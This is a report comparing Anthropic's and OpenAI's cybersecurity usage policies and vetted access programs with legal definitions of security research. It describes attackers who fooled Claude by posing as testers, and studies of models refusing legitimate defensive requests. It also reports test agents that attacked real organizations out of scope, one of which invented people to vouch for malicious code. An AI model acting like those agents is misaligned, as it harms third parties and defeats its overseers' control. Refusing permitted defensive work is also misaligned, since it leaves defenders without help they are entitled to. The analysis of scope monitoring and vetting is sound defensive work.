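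There is little evidence on how these rules work in practice. There seems to be no official count of how many researchers have avoided prosecution through the Dutch, Belgian or Portuguese route, or lost protection by missing a deadline, and the Portuguese law has been in force only since April. British industry groups argue that the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France and the United States all have less restrictive laws than the UK, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. Germany is an odd example, given what its own researchers say about section 202a.

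## What security work do AI usage policies allow?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, let users test other people's systems only with permission. On this point they are stricter than US prosecutors and than Belgian and Portuguese law, all of which can excuse a researcher who had no permission. Both companies issued new usage policies in the fall of 2026, and both run access programs that relax their models' security-related blocks for vetted users. In these programs, the companies ask for things that the US definition of good-faith research does not mention, such as a passport or a hardware login key.

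### Anthropic's ban and its exemption

Anthropic's policy has had a section on attacks against computers and networks since September 2025. Anthropic added it because people could use models that can act as agents to write malware and attack systems on a larger scale, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on November 12, 2026. Most of its changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's October 8 announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

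Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". They also need authorization to bypass security controls such as logins, or to build automated tools for breaking into many systems. The bans on malicious code and denial-of-service attacks do not mention authorization.

The section ends with an exemption for security research, testing and tool development. The work must comply with applicable law and meet one of three conditions:

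- The user owns or operates the system.
- The system owner has authorized the work.
- The work is within the scope of an authorized bug bounty program or vulnerability disclosure policy (an organization's published statement of how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws).

Because the exemption applies to the whole section, a consultant may write malicious code for a test his client has approved. The engineer may attack the router she bought, but she may use Claude to try other people's customer numbers on the manufacturer's website only if the manufacturer has invited such tests.

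Other sections of the policy have no such exemption. The fraud section bans phishing and social engineering, with no exception for a company that tests its own staff with fake emails. Anthropic probably does not mean to ban these tests, since nobody is defrauded, but the wording leaves some doubt. The same section bars users from getting around the "terms of other platforms or services". Read literally, that would stop a researcher from opening a second account on a website that allows only one, though the Justice Department has said it will not prosecute anyone for that alone.

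Users are also responsible for what their agents do. If a consultant's agent strays from the client's network onto a supplier's, the consultant has broken the policy, even if he didn't tell it to go there.

### OpenAI's general rule and its Cyber Abuse Policy

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, address hacking in a single line, which prohibits using the company's services for "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. OpenAI posted this version on October 21 and did not mention hacking in its summary of the changes.

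The policy prohibits compromising "another's" system, so the engineer can test her own router. But the consultant does compromise another's system when he breaks into his client's door controls, and the policy contains no exception for authorized tests. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, but it would be odd if every penetration tester needed one.

The Cyber Abuse Policy gives a better answer. Users must agree to it when they join Daybreak, the OpenAI security suite that includes the company's access program. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and includes dual-use activity that someone carries out:

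- with malicious intent,
- without proper authorization, or
- in excess of the authorization they have.

The second and third items closely resemble the two ways of breaking the CFAA. The first item goes further than the CFAA, which since *Van Buren* has not covered using permitted access for a bad purpose. A Daybreak user with a signed contract would still violate the Cyber Abuse Policy if he planned to sell the client's door codes to burglars.

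A longer version appears in the English-language terms of OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay application page that uses the program's earlier name. It forbids activities such as stealing credentials and moving from one compromised machine to the next. It permits research, responsible disclosure and authorized testing, provided the activity does not "enable real-world harm", target live systems without authorization or give "actionable assistance for abuse". The condition on harm is hard to apply because almost any working exploit could enable harm if misused. It is unclear whether this version still binds people who join under the Daybreak name.

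Daybreak's rule on targets is simpler. Users may work only on systems, applications, accounts, networks or data that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". "Explicitly" means that a researcher cannot infer permission from a company's silence. A public bug bounty page should count as explicit authorization, since it gives written permission to anyone who follows its terms. But OpenAI's rule, unlike Anthropic's, does not mention bug bounty programs.

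### Google, Meta and open-weight licenses

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy put less weight on permission. It banned uses that compromise the security of other people's services, such as making malware or phishing messages, and did not list the owner's authorization as an exception. Google could still make exceptions, for example for educational or scientific work, or where substantial public benefits outweighed the harm. A consultant would probably prefer Anthropic's wording, because under it his contract settles whether the work is allowed. A researcher without permission might prefer Google's, if she could persuade Google that the public would benefit.

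Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the models and run them on their own computers, and they put any usage rules in the license. Meta's license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, included an acceptable use policy that banned creating malware and interfering with computer systems. Meta could end the license of anyone who broke the rules, who then had to delete the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets people use the model for any purpose.

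A license like Meta's gives the developer grounds to sue, which matters to a company with lawyers and assets. It does little to stop a burglar who runs the model at home, because the developer cannot read his conversations or close his account, and he can retrain the model to refuse less often. Companies that host open-weight models for customers, however, see the requests and can enforce their own usage policies.

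The spread of such models also affects how strict a provider can usefully be. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many capable models, some open-weight, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason for getting OpenAI's own models to defenders first.

### Who is the "system owner"?

Anthropic's policy does not define "system owner", which matters most when someone tests licensed software on their own machine. The engineer owns her router but may not own her copy of its software. The ban covers flaws in "systems, networks, or applications". If an application's owner is its publisher, the ban applies to the engineer and to a student who looks for flaws in the web browser on his laptop.

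Both are safe if "system" in the exemption means the machine, since she owns the router and he owns the laptop and operates the browser. That reading is the more sensible one. Anthropic accepts independent researchers into its access program, and many of them study products whose makers never asked for tests. The Acting Register of Copyrights took a similar view of lawfully acquired devices in 2018. Still, the student has to rely on an interpretation that a cautious university lawyer might not accept.

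OpenAI's longer list of targets helps him, because he can say he operates the application. It also raises a question about accounts. Suppose the engineer opens two accounts on the manufacturer's website and tries to reach one from the other. She probably needs the manufacturer's permission, because the flaw is in the website, which isn't hers, even though both accounts are.

A smaller problem arises when a system's operator is not its owner. Under the copyright rule, either the landlord or the facilities company that runs the building's heating controls can authorize the consultant's test. Anthropic's exemption lets the facilities company test the controls itself, but says only the system owner can authorize others. OpenAI does not specify who must authorize the test. A consultant hired by the facilities company would be wise to get the landlord's signature as well.

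### What vetting changes

Anthropic and OpenAI block some security work that their policies allow. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. The access programs are meant to reduce these blocks for honest users.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the difference between access levels with a published flaw in web software. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered help with detecting the flaw. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to help test it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of users, built the tool for the live test. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it wanted the levels to work but not how reliably they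 did.

OpenAI started the program, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April, the participants included Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The program now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's program had a single level of access until Anthropic introduced the three tiers described in its help page *Cyber Verification Program* (updated October 6, 2026).

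| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
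| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organizations and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprise organizations | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

All three Anthropic tiers include the same recent models, and the tier determines how much the safeguards allow. At OpenAI, the tier also affects which models become more permissive. An individual with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but needs Red to get fewer from the newer GPT-6.2 models.

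### Anthropic's evidence and attestations

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and accept the program's terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Organizations must also declare that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, where a password alone is not enough to log in, and replace their API keys, the codes that let their software send requests to the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, as a hardware key does, and long-lived API keys will no longer be allowed. Anthropic also enforces the key requirements on its developer platform by keeping access off until the key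 settings comply.

Red Team Access requires proof of competence, and the proof depends on the applicant:

- A company's in-house red team, meaning staff who attack their own employer's systems as a test, must document the company's security program. A current security certificate will do, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. The team also names its leader, states its size, and provides professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
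- A government red team provides the same details about the team, but not about a wider security program.
- A testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalog.
- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two certified testers and a redacted document or client reference from the past 12 months.

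All of them attest to further controls, including background checks and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

Nearly all this evidence is about the applicant rather than the target. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list for testing firms includes no such confirmation, although their business is testing other people's systems. The usage policy still requires these firms to have permission, but they can apparently qualify for the tier without showing how they get it.

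Specialized Access addresses permission more directly, since applicants must show that they are authorized to test the kind of critical system involved. They must also explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and attest that they have two more controls, single sign-on (one central login for all of a company's services) and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

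Some activities stay banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with "stated malicious intent". The ban on denial of service is hard to reconcile with the usage policy's exemption, which seems to let a company flood its own server with traffic to test how much it can handle. The ban on "stated malicious intent" covers only people who say they mean harm.

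### OpenAI's evidence and attestations

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check, and turn on an account setting called Advanced Account Security, with at least one physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1, 2026 to meet the account requirements. Someone who later turns off Advanced Account Security can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

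An organization fills in a form about its work and completes a business identity check. OpenAI then decides whether the organization is suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Red needs separate approval and that the organization must enforce single sign-on. Red gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized security model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and by default it accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

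OpenAI gives less detail than Anthropic about what counts as proof. It may ask about an organization's security capabilities and plans, and considers identity, risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. It does not publish a list of certificates that would be enough. Without one, OpenAI can more easily accept an unusual applicant, but a small testing firm cannot tell beforehand whether it is likely to qualify.

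On the other hand, the terms on the Malay page require the applying organization to warrant that its answers are true and to report any important change. A false answer is a material breach of contract. The organization must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms and a third party has a claim as a result. A bank would take these terms seriously, but a criminal applying through a shell company would have much less reason to.

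The usage policies and the Cyber Abuse Policy still apply to both tiers. OpenAI wrote in May that its safeguards would still block vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting third parties' systems. It also warns Daybreak users that some safeguards remain even in Red. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not list permanent bans in its description of the two tiers, so users have to work out the limits from the general policies.

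### Clients and stored conversations

The consultant has his client's written permission, so he meets both companies' rules on targets. He may still be unable to use the access programs for the job.

Anthropic initially approves applicants only for internal use, which covers work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. A firm that works for clients must apply again for each service it offers. It usually registers a "managed service", in which its own staff operate Claude and the customer receives only results the staff have reviewed. A company officer must sign off. Anthropic can also approve defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves customers without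 approval can lose its access.

OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from Daybreak and directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner program. This exclusion is a little hard to reconcile with the rule that members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, unless that rule is meant for cases such as a bank testing a supplier's software with the supplier's consent. A consultant who tests buildings for paying clients would need the partner program.

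Researchers also have to consider what the provider stores. Anthropic requires everyone in its program to accept data retention so that it can watch for misuse, and by default people must be able to review automated warnings. It makes an exception for organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, but only for internal use. OpenAI does not make retention a condition in the same way. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of conversations, but an organization can request it separately. API projects with zero data retention generally need a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

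Retention gives a provider some of the evidence that a prosecutor would look for later. But it may leave a description of an unrepaired flaw in the client's doors on another company's servers, which the client's contract may forbid. Portuguese law also sets a deadline for researchers to delete data, so a researcher who pastes customer records into a conversation may not comply by deleting only her own copy.

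### How the policies compare with the legal definition

The table compares the companies' rules with the numbered elements of the US definition and the conditions that accompany it in the copyright exemption.

| US rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Element 1: solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in good faith | Security research, testing or tool development; no "solely" | No malicious intent; Daybreak is for defensive work |
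| Element 2: an environment designed to avoid harm | No duty to plan for safety in the exemption; the access program bans certain harmful acts | Longer Cyber Abuse Policy: the work must not enable real-world harm |
| Element 3: findings used primarily to promote security | No matching condition; extortion banned | No matching condition; responsible disclosure allowed but not required |
| Device condition: lawfully acquired | The user owns or operates the system | The user owns or operates the target |
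| Permission condition: the owner or operator authorizes the test | The system owner authorizes it, or it is within the scope of a bug bounty program or disclosure policy | Explicit authorization, which the user must not exceed |
| Other laws: still apply, but breaking one does not end the exemption | The work must comply with applicable law | Daybreak is only for lawful work |
| Researcher's identity and skills: no condition | Access program: identity checks; proof of competence for the higher tiers | Access program: identity checks; questions about an organization's capabilities |
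| Account security: no condition | Access program: login and API key rules, more in the higher tiers | Access program: hardware key for individuals, single sign-on for Red |

AI usage policies borrow most clearly from the legal definitions in requiring authorization. The providers give it more weight than the Justice Department, whose charging policy leaves out the device and permission conditions. The engineer who wants to check whether a website exposes its customers' data could not use Claude or GPT for the test without the owner's permission, even in a country whose law would protect her. The providers can defend this restriction because a model that helped everyone who claimed to be a researcher probe strangers' websites would also help thieves. The drawback is that organizations that refuse all outside testing get less scrutiny.

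The requirement to obey other laws is a less suitable condition to borrow, since the Copyright Office dropped a similar one in 2021. An engineer who breaks a state privacy law by recording her own insulin pump's radio signals falls outside Anthropic's exemption. She risks only losing her account, though, which is much milder than a copyright suit. A provider also has an obvious reason not to promise help with illegal acts.

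Neither company kept the word "solely", so a consultant's fee or a professor's plan to publish doesn't disqualify their work. Neither policy requires a careful plan the way element 2 does. The consultant who tests the door controls at noon without warning anyone fails the legal definition, but under Anthropic's exemption his client's permission is enough, as long as he breaks no law. Anthropic's list of permanent bans is closer to Portugal's approach because it rules out certain acts whatever the user's purpose.

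Element 3 is almost absent from both companies' policies. Neither has a rule about findings, so an engineer who finds a flaw in her own router, outside any bug bounty program, breaks no such rule by publishing exploit code the same day. Bug bounty hunters can still have disclosure duties indirectly, because Anthropic's access program covers their research only "within the program's rules", and a bounty program's rules often say when a researcher may publish.

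The companies added checks on people and accounts instead of a rule about findings. The account checks make sense because a thief who steals a vetted researcher's password also gets a model with fewer blocks. A hardware key makes a stolen password much harder to use.

The rules on credentials are more debatable, since the US definition is open to amateurs. Being excluded from the higher tiers does not make a student a criminal, and she can still use the standard models or apply for Defense Access or Blue. But Anthropic restricts exploit development to Red Team Access, which no individual can get, and OpenAI reserves Daybreak Red for organizations. A bug bounty hunter who works alone may therefore have full permission to attack a target but be unable to get the model to write the exploit the company wants as proof.

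## How well do AI providers tell researchers from attackers?

Anthropic and OpenAI both make permission the main test of whether someone may attack a system, but their models usually have only the user's word that they have permission. Ordinary computer systems check a person's authority with passwords or cryptographic credentials, but *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) points out that language models infer it from the wording of the conversation. As a result, providers sometimes help attackers who claim to be testers and refuse testers who are telling the truth.

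### Attackers who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers claimed they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases and extracted private data.

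The false story worked long enough for the attacks to start. At the peak of the activity, Claude was carrying out several operations a second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

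Anthropic apparently caught the group by its behavior rather than by finding a flaw in its story. Activity on this scale is suspicious, but a more patient attacker who targets one company at a time might be harder to catch, because they could look much like a consultant running an automated test for a client.

Other attackers may have real evidence that they do security research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. This person claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker could have shown a provider a genuine record of paid security research.

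Anthropic also investigated a Chinese-speaking espionage group. Two members were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. The group looked for flaws in security products and tested them in its own lab, much as the engineer tests the router she bought. But it also tried to break into the same kinds of products at government organizations. Someone who saw only the lab work might reasonably have called it research.

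Some attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their requests appeared to come from legitimate businesses. One person used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The access programs' rules on replacing keys make this harder but can't prevent it, because some of the break-ins took only a few hours. Groups have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and the access programs themselves. One attacker tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

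Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. In the hacking cases, it found no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That may mean the safeguards work, or that Anthropic has not yet caught the people who got past them.

Nobody knows what share of attackers a provider misses, because its reports can only describe the ones it caught. Victims do not always notice attacks either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company told two organizations that its models had broken into their systems during tests, and that neither organization had detected the break-in.

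### Defenders whom models refused

Some of the best evidence on wrongly refused requests comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, responded to 2,390 requests for help from the student defenders. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least, at 6.6%.

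The models refused some ordinary defensive requests much more often. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware, but none about analyzing logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorization, the defending team or the competition, and 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest this may be because a claim of authorization signals that the request is sensitive, or because it resembles the false claims that attackers make.

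The researchers tested whether the refusals could be explained by people mentioning their authorization mainly when they ask for something that sounds dangerous. They reworded refused requests to remove the mention but keep the technical content, and the refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the mention itself caused some of the refusals.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study's percentages imply that only about 130 requests mentioned authorization, so the drop amounts to roughly eleven answers. Models' responses also vary between attempts, so some of the refused requests might have succeeded if repeated word for word. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that both mentioned authorization and used a word like "exploit", seems to rest on about ten requests.

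The refusal counts were also rough. Software that searched for set phrases labeled 50% of a sample of 200 answers as refusals, while human judges found 35%. The safest conclusion is that stating one's authorization did not reliably help with these models. That is still a problem for a policy that depends on authorization, because an honest user who explains why the work is allowed may gain nothing by it.

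### Newer models and conflicting results

More recent models still refuse a lot of harmless work. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten models on 430 tasks, each built around a known flaw. They made three separate requests for each task:

- Find and explain a flaw in the program.
- Write a proof of concept, meaning a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.
- Write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as running code on the machine.

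Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still need to turn it into a real attack. The researchers counted explanations and low-rated proofs of concept as safe, and high-rated proofs of concept and all exploits as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and produced correct results for 59–64% of the risky requests that could be checked.

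Saebo and colleagues measured how dangerous an answer would be, not whether the person asking is honest. They always scored refusing to write an exploit as correct. But a consultant with his client's permission may need an exploit, and Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's access program both allow for that. A model could therefore refuse consultants and attackers alike without being marked wrong.

Even separating safe requests from risky ones was hard. Two experts rating the same proof of concept disagreed on whether it was safe or risky about 18% of the time, although they had the technical details and did not have to guess who was asking.

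Other researchers have found almost no refusals. *PentestEval* (2025) reports that older models, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, refused only six of 648 requests to write or revise exploits. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by four models on a test system, with no lasting refusals. The researchers described all 400 to the models as authorized penetration tests, so the results do not show how much that description affected refusals. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but the researchers withdrew the figure after finding that they had counted errors from an overloaded service as refusals.

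These results are hard to reconcile with those from the student competition. Averaging them would be a mistake because the studies used different models and tasks and counted refusals differently. Still, they show that a claim of authorization does not always have the same effect.

### Accounts from people at work

Practitioners' accounts are anecdotes, and people whom a model blocks have more reason to write about it than people whom it helps. But these accounts do show how a refusal can hinder defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. To do this they had to submit real attack commands, and the model providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these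 safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. Anthropic's usage policy plainly allows a company to investigate a break-in on its own systems, as Hugging Face was doing. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

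One tester reported being both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocked his question about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. He applied to Anthropic's access program and was approved a few days later. He then found that Claude would still write a type of malicious program that his approval expressly excluded, and he wrote that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This was in April 2026, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers and their longer lists of evidence.

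The providers admit that they block legitimate work. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Anthropic warns that even approved members of its access program may have permitted work refused or blocked while the company tries to reduce these false positives.

Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who gave up after a refusal. Some will have moved to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, and others may have dropped the project without telling anyone. The competition data records single requests, so it doesn't show what the students did next.

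It is also unclear whether the access programs have reduced either kind of mistake, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published figures. To find out, a provider could compare how often its safeguards block the same people before and after approval. It could also report how many approved accounts it later banned for misuse, although that number would again leave out attackers it never noticed.

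### When an agent goes beyond a real permission

Even if a provider judges every user correctly, an AI agent working for a consultant with a valid contract may attack a network other than the client's. Several organizations discovered in 2026 that this could happen in their own tests.

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude was doing authorized exercises that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. A configuration mistake gave the test machines internet access, and Claude broke into three real organizations. One of them had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that this company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January.

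The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

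OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", but the attack went ahead. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

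Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI had turned off or reduced some of the usual safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. But the consultant's agent could easily make Opus 4.7's mistake, for example by attacking a supplier whose name resembles the client's, and he would be responsible under Anthropic's usage policy.

Clearer instructions would probably help. None of Anthropic's prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 exercise with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package on the open internet while insisting that it was in a simulation. In reruns with stronger hints that the internet was real, it acknowledged a greater risk of harm but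 kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

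## Which legal criteria can an AI provider check?

A written list of targets is one of the few legal conditions that a provider can compare with what its model does. Most of the others concern things that happen on the user's side of the conversation or have not happened yet. The conditions fall into four classes:

- Observable: the provider can judge the condition from the conversation, the account or the model's own actions.
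- Verifiable: the provider cannot see whether the user meets the condition, but can check it against outside evidence.
- Declared: the provider has only the user's word.
- Later: the condition depends on what the user does after the model has answered.

The table sorts ten conditions from the laws and policies covered so far. Three of them (sole purpose, design that avoids harm, and use of findings) make up the definition of good-faith research in the Justice Department's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The "usual class" applies when a user asks a question and gets a written answer.

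| Criterion | Usual class | Reason | When the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership or lawful acquisition | Declared | A conversation does not show who bought a device | Verifiable for a website, because its operator can prove control of it |
| Authorization | Verifiable | The owner may have published an invitation or signed an agreement | Declared if the owner agreed by phone or the contract is confidential |
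| Scope | Verifiable | A bounty page or contract lists the targets | Observable when the model runs the commands itself |
| Sole purpose | Declared | Only the user knows the purpose | Observable if the user states a bad one |
| Harm-avoiding design | Declared | The user takes most precautions outside the conversation | Partly observable when the model runs the test |
| Banned methods | Observable | The request usually describes the technique | Declared if the technique has a harmless use, such as a load test on the user's own server |
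| Reporting | Later | There is nothing to report yet | Verifiable once a public catalog credits the user with the flaw |
| Use of findings | Later | The user decides what to do with the answer | Observable if the user asks the model to write a ransom note |
| Data deletion | Later | The data are on the user's computers | Observable for files in a workspace that the provider hosts |
| Compliance with other laws | Declared | It depends on contracts, countries and facts that even the user may not know | Later, if a court rules on the user's conduct |

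An AI provider normally can't observe or verify any of the three elements of the US definition when a request arrives. Conditions about the target are easier to check, which may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI built their rules around permission.

Banned methods are the only criterion a provider can usually observe immediately. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request. Anthropic's classifiers interrupted the work of van de Meer, a German practitioner, whose *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. This gives the provider more evidence, but a file full of attack commands may belong to an investigator, as it did at Hugging Face.

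### When the model runs the commands

If the consultant tells an agent to run the test instead of asking for advice, the provider can compare each command with the contract to check whether the test stays in scope. The provider can also check part of the condition on harm by using the logs to see how many records the agent opened and whether it changed any.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 30 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking the written scope. In one task, the client asks whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted support ticket, and forbids changing any ticket's owner. The agent is allowed to try opening the ticket, but the site also has an internal function that lets the agent assign the ticket to itself, which would break the rule.

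Across eight models, the share of runs that stayed within scope ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Agents on real jobs would probably do better, since they often have a permitted way to finish. The violations were visible in the record, which matters more to a provider. A simple test caught some of them by checking whether the agent had submitted a secret code from behind the boundary. A second AI model that read the full list of commands found 331 more. In a sample of its verdicts that the researchers audited, it had caught all 36 violations but wrongly flagged some runs that stayed within scope.

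That second model had a prepared list of forbidden places and actions for each task. A provider may not have such a list, because a real contract may refer only to "the client's network".

Stopping a forbidden command before it runs would be better still. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes replacing written instructions with a signed digital grant that names the client, the tester, the permitted systems and actions, and an expiry date. Software outside the model checks each action against the grant, so nothing the model reads or decides during the test can widen the scope.

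When dos Santos tested this in his own open-source tool, it rejected altered grants and grants signed with the wrong key. But when the main target lay outside the grant, the tool still began gathering information about it. The signature also proved only that the signer held the right key, and the signer could be the tester. He recommends a version in which only the client holds the signing key, so that the consultant can show his grant to a provider but can't write one himself.

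Even with good software, it will sometimes be unclear whether a target is in scope. For example, a contract might cover every address under example.com except staging.example.com, and the test might then turn up internal-staging.example.com. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a newly found system is in scope and sends borderline cases to a person. That seems sensible, as long as the agent waits for the person's answer.

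### Proving control of a website

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an AI agent that runs penetration tests, and customers must prove that they control a website before the agent tests it. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes two main methods. In both, AWS gives the customer a unique code. The customer either adds it to the domain's records in the DNS, the internet's address directory, or puts it in a file at a set location on the web server. Once AWS finds the code, the agent may test the site.

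The check is cheap and quick, and the customer does not have to hand over a contract. But as Sahib, Huque and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Control Validation using DNS*, a draft internet standard, explain, it proves only that the user had enough control over the domain to place the code there. They list several ways it can go wrong:

- An attacker can forge the directory's reply, so that the provider "finds" a code that nobody placed there. Digitally signed DNS records, known as DNSSEC, guard against this.
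- The code may stay in place for years after the person who added it has left. A new owner of the domain can also copy an old code, because DNS records are public.
- The check may cover more than the domain's administrator intended. In a large organization, the person who runs one service may have no authority over the rest of the domain.

AWS's rules make the last problem more likely, because a customer who verifies example.com may also test all its subdomains. If an outside payment company runs billing.example.com, the customer could test that company's systems without its consent.

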